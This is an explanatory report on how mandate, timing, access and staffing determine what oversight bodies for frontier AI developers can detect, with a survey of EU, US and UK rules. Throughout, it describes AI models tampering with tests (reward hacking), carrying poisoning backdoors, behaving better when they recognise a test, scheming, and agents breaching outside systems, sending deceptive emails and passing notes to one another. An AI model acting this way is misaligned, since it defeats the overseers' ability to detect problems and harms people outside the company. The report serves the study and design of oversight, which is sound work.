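# Oversight bodies for frontier AI developers: how mandate, timing, access and staffing decide what they can detect

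## What must go right for an oversight body to detect a problem?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Much of what they do about safety happens out of public view, and outsiders such as regulators, government institutes, auditors and non-profit evaluators now try to check it. An oversight body is any organisation outside a developer's management that does this checking, including a board committee independent of the executives. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised outsiders a closer look after AI agents being tested at the two companies got into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, 2026).

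### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes model development as a series of stages that often overlap. Different things can go wrong at each stage.

In pre-training, a neural network learns broad general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio by adjusting its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections). This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Since much of the material comes from the public web, an outsider can try to plant harmful examples in it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared. As few as 250 poisoned examples were enough at every size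 tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on up to twenty times as much clean data. Gibberish is harmless, and much bigger models may behave differently, but a tester who never enters the trigger will see nothing wrong with a model poisoned this way.

Post-training follows, and one of its main techniques is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader is flawed, the model can score highly by exploiting the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model scored on whether its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that the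 reinforcement learning that companies use in production increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, but outside testers have mostly worked with the final one. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research describes how a bad tendency could be visible in a middle checkpoint but not in the final one. For example, staff might notice alarming passages in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, and respond by training it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the final model's reasoning looks fine, and it is hard to tell whether the tendency is gone or has only stopped showing. Apollo thinks concealed misbehaviour is likely to be much easier to spot in mid-training,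 but is very uncertain about this.

A company's own staff often start using a model well before the public does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The conditions differ a good deal from those for customers. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the model may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. An AI agent with such permissions could pursue an aim that nobody gave it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, lists sabotaging AI research and copying the model's own weights out of the company's computers among the possibilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) assumes that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies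 that build them. If so, the most capable systems will, for a time, also have the lightest safeguards.

Public release opens a model to users the developer does not know, some of whom misuse it deliberately. Developers typically add refusal training and content filters to public products, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

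Developers continue to fine-tune a model after release, change its settings and connect it to new tools, and any of these changes can undo a property that testers confirmed earlier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion may therefore become misleading within days or weeks.

### Four forms of oversight

Continuous presence means that the overseer's own people work at the developer for weeks or longer and can follow events as they happen. Kwon and Casper cite the US nuclear power regulator, which keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The nearest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator. For example, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) that six METR employees have office space and employee-level access at Anthropic.

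In periodic inspection, the overseer examines the site or product at intervals. Final-checkpoint testing is a brief periodic inspection in which outsiders test the finished model shortly before public release. The developer's launch schedule largely determines when it happens. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, was promised five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

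An auditor starts with a company's written claims, or a written standard the company has to meet, examines records, technology and conduct against them, and concludes whether the claims are accurate or the company meets the standard. An auditor who finds something odd has to ask which claim or requirement it bears on, whereas an inspector can pursue it regardless. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their scope as issues emerge.

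An investigation after an incident starts too late to detect the incident itself, which somebody has already noticed, but it may find related problems that nobody had reported. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

A single body can combine these forms. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture; reviews after major releases and serious incidents; and continuous automated monitoring of settings that change from day to day.

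### Five steps from a problem to someone who can act

Whatever form an oversight body takes, detecting a problem depends on five successive steps. The model that learns to tamper with its tests during reinforcement learning can illustrate them.

1. The problem lies within the body's mandate, meaning what it is entitled or required to examine and what it can compel. A body that may look only at released products has no standing to ask about a training run. Kwon and Casper find a limit of this sort in a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally.

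2. Someone looks while the evidence exists. The tampering may be plain in the middle checkpoints and invisible in the last one. METR, which has itself tested models before release, writes that such testing does nothing to catch systems that misbehave during training or internal use.

3. The access granted shows the problem. With black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs and nothing more, a tester may see a correct-looking answer and miss the reasoning that led to the tampering. The model may also recognise that it is under test and behave well for the duration, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says has become more common. And the relevant model may be one that the overseer has never heard of. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem: the auditor has to confirm that the company has not left out any relevant system or training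 run.

4. The staff recognise what they see. An altered test can pass for an ordinary bug fix, and the reader of the transcript has to know the difference. For the gravest suspicions there is little experience to draw on. Apollo Research says that nobody has yet seen a scheming model (one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend) emerge in the wild, so that it is unclear how to test for one correctly even with perfect access.

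5. The finding reaches someone who can act on it, such as an executive who can stop the training run or a regulator with the power to intervene. A contract can get in the way. Some agreements between developers and evaluators can bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a contract seen by Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

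The last step counts as part of detection even though somebody already knows about the problem by then. The delay that matters for safety, the detection lag, runs from the start of a problem to its discovery by someone able to act, and an evaluator under a confidentiality clause may not be able to act.

Sometimes all five steps succeed. Brundage and colleagues cite two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testing identified safety issues that the developers addressed before releasing the models.

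### The arithmetic of the chain

If every step has to succeed, the chance of detection is the product of the chances of the steps:

P(detection) = P(mandate) × P(timing | mandate) × P(access | mandate, timing) × P(recognition | mandate, timing, access) × P(delivery | all four earlier steps)

The vertical bar means "given that". If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance of detecting a problem is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33%. A body that does fairly well at every step therefore misses about two problems in three. To reach 80% overall, it would need about 96% at every step. If one step falls to 10% while the other four stay at 80%, the overall chance drops to about 4%. These percentages are illustrative and were not measured at any real body.

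| Chances at the five steps | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|
| All five at 80% | 32.8% |
| Four at 80%, one at 10% | 4.1% |
| Weak step raised from 10% to 20%, the rest at 80% | 8.2% |
| Weak step left at 10%, one other raised from 80% to 90% | 4.6% |
| Weak step left at 10%, the other four raised to 100% | 10.0% |

Raising the weak step by ten percentage points doubles the overall chance of detection, whereas raising a strong step by the same amount adds about half a point. Even if every other step were perfect, the overall chance could not exceed the weak step's 10%, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. It therefore makes sense to look at the weakest step first, although the order can change depending on how hard each step is to improve. Hiring a second specialist takes only a salary, for example, and is easier than widening a mandate, which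 may need a statute.

The chain has to be worked out separately for each kind of problem, because the conditions in the formula matter as much as the numbers. If a body receives 80% of the records it requests, but the missing 20% are mostly about unreleased models, its chance of passing the access step is far below 80% for a problem that arises in internal deployment. An average over all requests would hide this.

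A second oversight body improves the chance of detecting a problem, but how much depends on whether the two bodies fail for the same reasons. If each has a 33% chance of detecting a problem and they fail independently, at least one will detect it about 55% of the time. The second body adds much less if both work under the same access terms and arrive in the same week before release.

### Detecting, verifying and preventing

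Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Detection has no such fixed target. The agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026 illustrate the difference. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not incentivise models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Checking the claim about internal use comes close to an open search, because Apollo has to look for anything that would contradict it. But the search is still limited to what the claims cover, and all four would remain true if thieves copied the model's weights.

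Readers of an audit easily forget its limits. Accountants have long recognized an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the auditor's narrower job. Readers are prone to misread a clean report on a frontier developer in the same way.

An oversight body can detect a problem and still fail to prevent harm, because the damage may already be done or nobody may act on the finding. Some harms are also hard to correct after discovery. METR observes that a company can end the risk from public use by withdrawing a model, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but once the trained weights exist, somebody may steal them even if no further training takes place.

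Oversight may also prevent harm without detecting any. Brundage and colleagues suggest, but do not measure, that developers that expect independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If they are right, a good overseer will sometimes have little to report, so one cannot tell from a short list of findings alone whether the developer is careful or the overseer is missing problems.

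## Who oversees frontier AI developers now, and what can they compel?

Mandate, the first of the five steps, depends largely on the law, which varies considerably from place to place. Of the government bodies in the table, only the European Commission can already require a frontier developer to open a model to outside testing. California can require documents, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The US federal government and the United Kingdom test models when a developer agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own oversight bodies. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

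| Body or instrument | What it may examine | Compelled or invited | Start | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Documents about general-purpose models on the EU market, then the models themselves | Can compel | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
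| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Can compel documents | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors | No access to developers through the registry itself | Laws of autumn 2026 | None on developers through the registry itself |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As California, plus compliance through an outside auditor | Can compel documents and an annual audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
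| New York, RAISE Act | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Can compel documents | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) | Risk plans, incident reports, findings of licensed verifiers | Would compel | Not law | Under revision |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers submit | Invited | Operating | None |
| Federal pre-release review | Models that the head of the National Security Agency designates | Invited | Order of June 2026, framework of August 2026 | None stated |
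| White House Accord | Companies' own controls, through an auditor they appoint | Companies' promise | 29 September 2026 | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal AI policy | No stated power over companies | 4 October 2026 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | Invited | 2023 | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's safety practices and releases | Internal authority | 2024 | Can halt a release |
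| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's direction, through the board | Internal authority | 2023 | Can elect and remove directors |

### The European Union

The AI Act entered into force in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt a developer from these duties. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so a company can have different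 obligations for different models.

The Commission normally begins with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The request is legally binding, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers do not settle whether the provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may request access through an API (an interface that lets a program send a model inputs and collect its outputs) or through other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint independent experts to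 carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access faces a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A tester who has a model's source code but not its weights cannot look inside the trained model. Under draft procedural rules, the European Commission could inspect weights and hosting infrastructure, among other things, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

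The Commission's strongest power comes from Article 93, which lets it call on a provider to correct a breach, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that sells across Europe, losing that market could easily cost more than the fine.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests, whereas Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training material. Accounts differ on how many companies received the safety questions. Mondaq gives the figure of 30 for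 the training-material requests, but Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing safety and security answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the recipients. A request comes before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law.

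### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. State officials therefore rely on what developers choose to report, and SB 53 gives them no right to test models themselves.

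Illinois and New York have passed laws that follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to send the summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency management agency and adds an annual independent third-party audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification, because earlier frameworks generally relied on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

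The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including whether it follows the safety framework it wrote itself. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year need an audit, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

In the autumn of 2026, California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which can help a developer find a qualified auditor but does not oblige the developer to hire one. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers' models.

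### The US federal government

No federal law specific to frontier AI yet gives anyone the power to examine a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models for national security risks before their release, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models to it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

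President Trump added a second route by executive order on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of cyber capability, and developers may give the government access to these models 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the 30 days run before a developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government should therefore see the model somewhat more than 30 days before its public launch.

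In August the White House showed leading companies a framework for these reviews, and they agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some details of it from people familiar with the process: officials from several agencies will run the reviews, and developers should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. It is unclear what happens if a review finds a danger. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked in an interview with CIO Dive whether the government would then try to block the release or insist on changes.

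Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to hear from the team and the auditor. The controls are supposed to cover training as well as deployment. But the Accord is voluntary, and according to Crowell & Moring, it says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

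Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. Nothing released in its first days gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton has since said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that the Force is considering mandatory reporting for developers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the Force has 120 days to make recommendations, which would make them due around the start of February 2027.

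Congress could change these arrangements by passing the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The bill would make developers of the largest models plan for severe risks, disclose safety incidents and let independent verifiers check their work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of verification, says the government would license the verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

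Trahan outlined changes on 19 November that would partly address this. They would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The changes also matter for Illinois. The July version would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's version would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the rewrite by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

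### The United Kingdom and the companies' own bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory powers, so a developer could legally decline to share its next model with it. Even so, the Institute has obtained some of the best access of any public body. In July 2026 it ran cyber tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safety classifiers (filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests) switched off. Nolan reports that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. A tester with access only to the customer version could not have set up the tests this way.

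OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model. No American AI law now in force explicitly gives a public official that power. The committee can also ask about a training run or an internal tool without waiting for a release. Its weakness is access, because it depends heavily on what OpenAI's staff bring to it.

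Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company indirectly, through the board. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, hold a special class of shares that entitles them to elect directors, eventually a majority. They can therefore change who supervises Anthropic's executives, but the Trust is not set up to inspect models. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

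### What a narrow mandate leaves out

Many of these duties begin when a company releases a model, but a model may learn to tamper with its tests months earlier. OpenAI's committee could ask about such a model during training, but only if it were OpenAI's. California might eventually receive a summary that mentions the tampering, if the developer had noticed it and thought it serious enough. The federal reviewers would get a launch-ready version, from which the evidence may have disappeared.

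Internal deployment is harder to place under EU law. Article 3(63) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. These positions are compatible for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its provider then has to answer for how it was developed, but they are harder to reconcile for a model that never leaves the company. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model used only to help researchers build its successor might fall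 within that exception, although a regulator could argue that the successor is a product and that the model's use is essential to it.

OpenAI researchers traced the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to early May 2026, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A mandate that starts at release would not have covered those notes. SB 53 does cover internal use, but the developer's own periodic summary is unlikely to mention a pattern that the developer has not yet understood.

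Nolan cites a report that the federal framework would limit employees' access to a submitted model during the review window. That would help restrict internal use for up to 30 days, but staff may already have been using the model for some time.

Some models, developers and uses also fall outside these rules. The federal tests for deciding which models to cover measure cyber capability, so a model with ordinary hacking skills could escape designation even if it had a strong tendency to deceive its developers. The federal framework also appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Illinois does not require audits of developers that earn less than $500 million a year, even if they train very large models. The EU Act does not cover military uses, as Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, acknowledged in Agence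 Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

A wide mandate would not solve all of this. Regulators with the power to examine every training run would still need staff who can interpret the results, and companies have legitimate reasons to protect unreleased work. But without the mandate, a regulator cannot investigate even when a whistleblower tells it where to look, while an understaffed regulator that has the mandate can at least choose what to examine first.

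### Voluntary or statutory?

Voluntary arrangements are quicker to set up than binding rules. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The White House went from an executive order to a framework that the companies accepted in about two months. Saxena reports that Obernolte has complained of "a frustratingly slow process" in Congress.

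They can also bring in expertise early. By May 2026 the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the Commission, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, could not say whether it would get access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* presents this as European dependence. A developer may well be more willing to show an unprotected model to specialists who cannot fine it. Clayton uses similar reasoning to call for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and industry.

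The third argument, flexibility, counts against putting detailed testing rules in legislation but not against a legal right of access. Testing methods change faster than statutes, and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He still proposes a statute, which would fix the goal and let competing verifiers improve their methods.

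The same events in May also support the case for statutory powers. The Commission's access to models then depended on each company. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic was still in talks and later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The episode shows how much an overseer without powers to compel access depends on each company's willingness to cooperate. It is little evidence of how well compulsion works, because the Commission could not yet compel anyone.

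Whether a voluntary evaluator or a regulator with legal powers detects more problems depends partly on which companies have the problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a voluntary evaluator detects 60% of problems at the companies that let it in, and that a regulator with legal powers but poorer access detects 40% of problems at every company. If a share *s* of all problems occurs at companies that take part, the voluntary scheme detects 0.6 × *s* of the total, which exceeds the regulator's 40% only if *s* is greater than two-thirds. Whatever the real detection rates, if careless companies are less likely to invite evaluators, *s* will be lower than the share of companies that take part, so the participation rate will overstate the share of problems within the scheme's reach. A company that usually cooperates can have the same effect by withholding the one model that worries its staff.

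A voluntary scheme may also put pressure on companies without giving them the protections of law. A statute has to be public, and companies can challenge decisions made under it in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that Washington was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Jain worries that an administration could use the process to punish companies for political reasons. Critics who want stricter oversight also dislike the secrecy, because outsiders cannot judge the quality of a review without knowing its criteria.

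Statutory powers are still unproven, and they differ greatly in strength. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, or 3% of that revenue. The highest penalty in Illinois for a repeated violation is $3 million, or 0.015%, which such a company could treat as a cost of doing business. Bad publicity might hurt it more than the fine. Developers have also helped to write the rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law. Their knowledge may have made the law more workable, but taking part also gave them a chance to keep out duties they disliked.

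Voluntary testing and legal powers can support each other. A regulator can appoint specialists who gained their experience in voluntary testing, and a company has more reason to agree to testing early if it knows the regulator could require it. But a legal duty works only if people have the means to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law on this point, because its requirements for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not state. Illinois will need auditors who can do the work by the time its audit duty starts, about eighteen months after the law was signed.

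## When in a model's life does an overseer need to be looking?

Until 2026, outside testers mostly saw a frontier model once, shortly before its public release. That timing works for catching some problems, above all misuse by customers. It is too late for problems that begin in training or in the company's own use of a model, as several of the incidents that came to light in 2026 did.

### Final-checkpoint testing, 2023 to 2026

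Governments and companies took up pre-release testing in 2023. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies, including one to test new models for the ability to copy themselves. In October the president signed an executive order that would require companies to report test results to the government. In November 29 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which makes developers of the most powerful systems responsible for keeping them safe, including through testing. TIME reported in March 2024 that the testers were less confident than the politicians. "The evals [evaluations] are not ready," said Chris Painter, METR's policy director.

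The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the US government, describes work with developers on models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, typically before release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months that testers had for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and the cuts affected both OpenAI's own staff and other groups that assess its models. In July 2026 some testers were still complaining to Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they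 had days where they once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows were short because testing is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies.

In its note on GPT-4.5, METR (2025) wrote that its evaluations could not rule out all large-scale risks from such models, partly because the tests did not address internal deployment, a gap that more days of testing would not have closed.

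The companies have since accepted part of this criticism. In September 2026 they promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors begin with models during training and internal use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and read the model's reasoning from reinforcement learning runs alongside the rewards it received, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. The US government has changed less and still asks for a model as close to launch-ready as possible for its voluntary reviews, which in effect limits them to final-checkpoint testing.

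### The argument that the end is too late

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company, through theft, misuse by employees or its own unintended behaviour. Testing before sale works for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer. METR instead compares frontier models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before deployment. It wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

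Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeats the point about internal use and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Suppose a developer's monitoring software covers its main system for running agents but not an experimental one that a few teams prefer. A tester could question the model extensively without discovering the gap. Somebody has to examine the company while staff are using the model. Apollo also objects that a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

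The same month, Apollo could cite a real case, the July breach of Hugging Face. It happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI says a research model available only inside the company was mainly responsible. Testing the final checkpoint before release could not have caught it, because that model was not being released. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the piece. METR had made much the same argument twenty months earlier, before there was an incident to support it.

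Tests had given some warning, however. LawAI notes that a few months before the breach, METR had found models that "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Tests can reveal a tendency that later models share, even if they cannot predict when or where one of those models will act on it.

Some of the claims an evaluator has to check are about a model's past. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. An outsider with the finished model can test whether it tries to subvert its developers' control and study how readable its reasoning is. But nobody can check the claims about training and internal deployment without records from those periods.

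### What testing before release still catches

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, goes further in a post quoted by Axios, writing, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He may well be right about a model that pursues its own aims, since it can do damage as soon as it can act, but he is wrong about misuse by customers, because criminals can't use a model through its public interface until it is released. METR says pre-release testing can prevent many harms of this kind, such as cybercrime through a model's API or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and calls it "likely a necessary measure".

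*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need to measure what a model can do before they add safety measures, and then measure whether those measures work. Most companies reported only one of the two. A model that refuses every dangerous request might be incapable of helping, or it might be very capable and have a filter that someone will eventually get around. The test of the safeguards has to come late, because a checkpoint from the middle of training does not yet have them.

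Release is also a natural time to make a company fix problems. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the routine to NPR as testing, fixing, testing again and then deciding whether to release. This works only if evaluators have time for a second round of tests, and in four days they can hardly finish the first. The decision matters even more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

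Even if testing happened earlier, the results would cover only the situations that the testers tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond those situations.

### What earlier access costs

Critics often object that outside testing delays the launch. Apollo Research argues that checks during training would delay it less, because they can run in parallel with the training, whereas a test of the finished model holds up the release for as long as it lasts. The argument about the schedule is plausible, but staff would still have to explain their work to outsiders during their busiest months. The process review, one of Apollo's proposals, would also have developers record each change they made to a training run and what prompted it. Apollo does not expect the offer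 of debugging help to persuade companies to accept outside checks, since they know more about their own training than any outsider does.

The easiest way for an evaluator to look earlier is to send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its own checkpoints and get the results back. Apollo thinks developers should start doing this right away. But the evaluator cannot follow up on an odd answer and has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly. Direct access to the checkpoints solves both problems but exposes more of the company's secrets. A competitor could use a large collection of a model's raw reasoning to train an imitation, so Apollo suggests keeping the analysis on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them. Secrets that fit into one sentence are harder to protect this way, so for those the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

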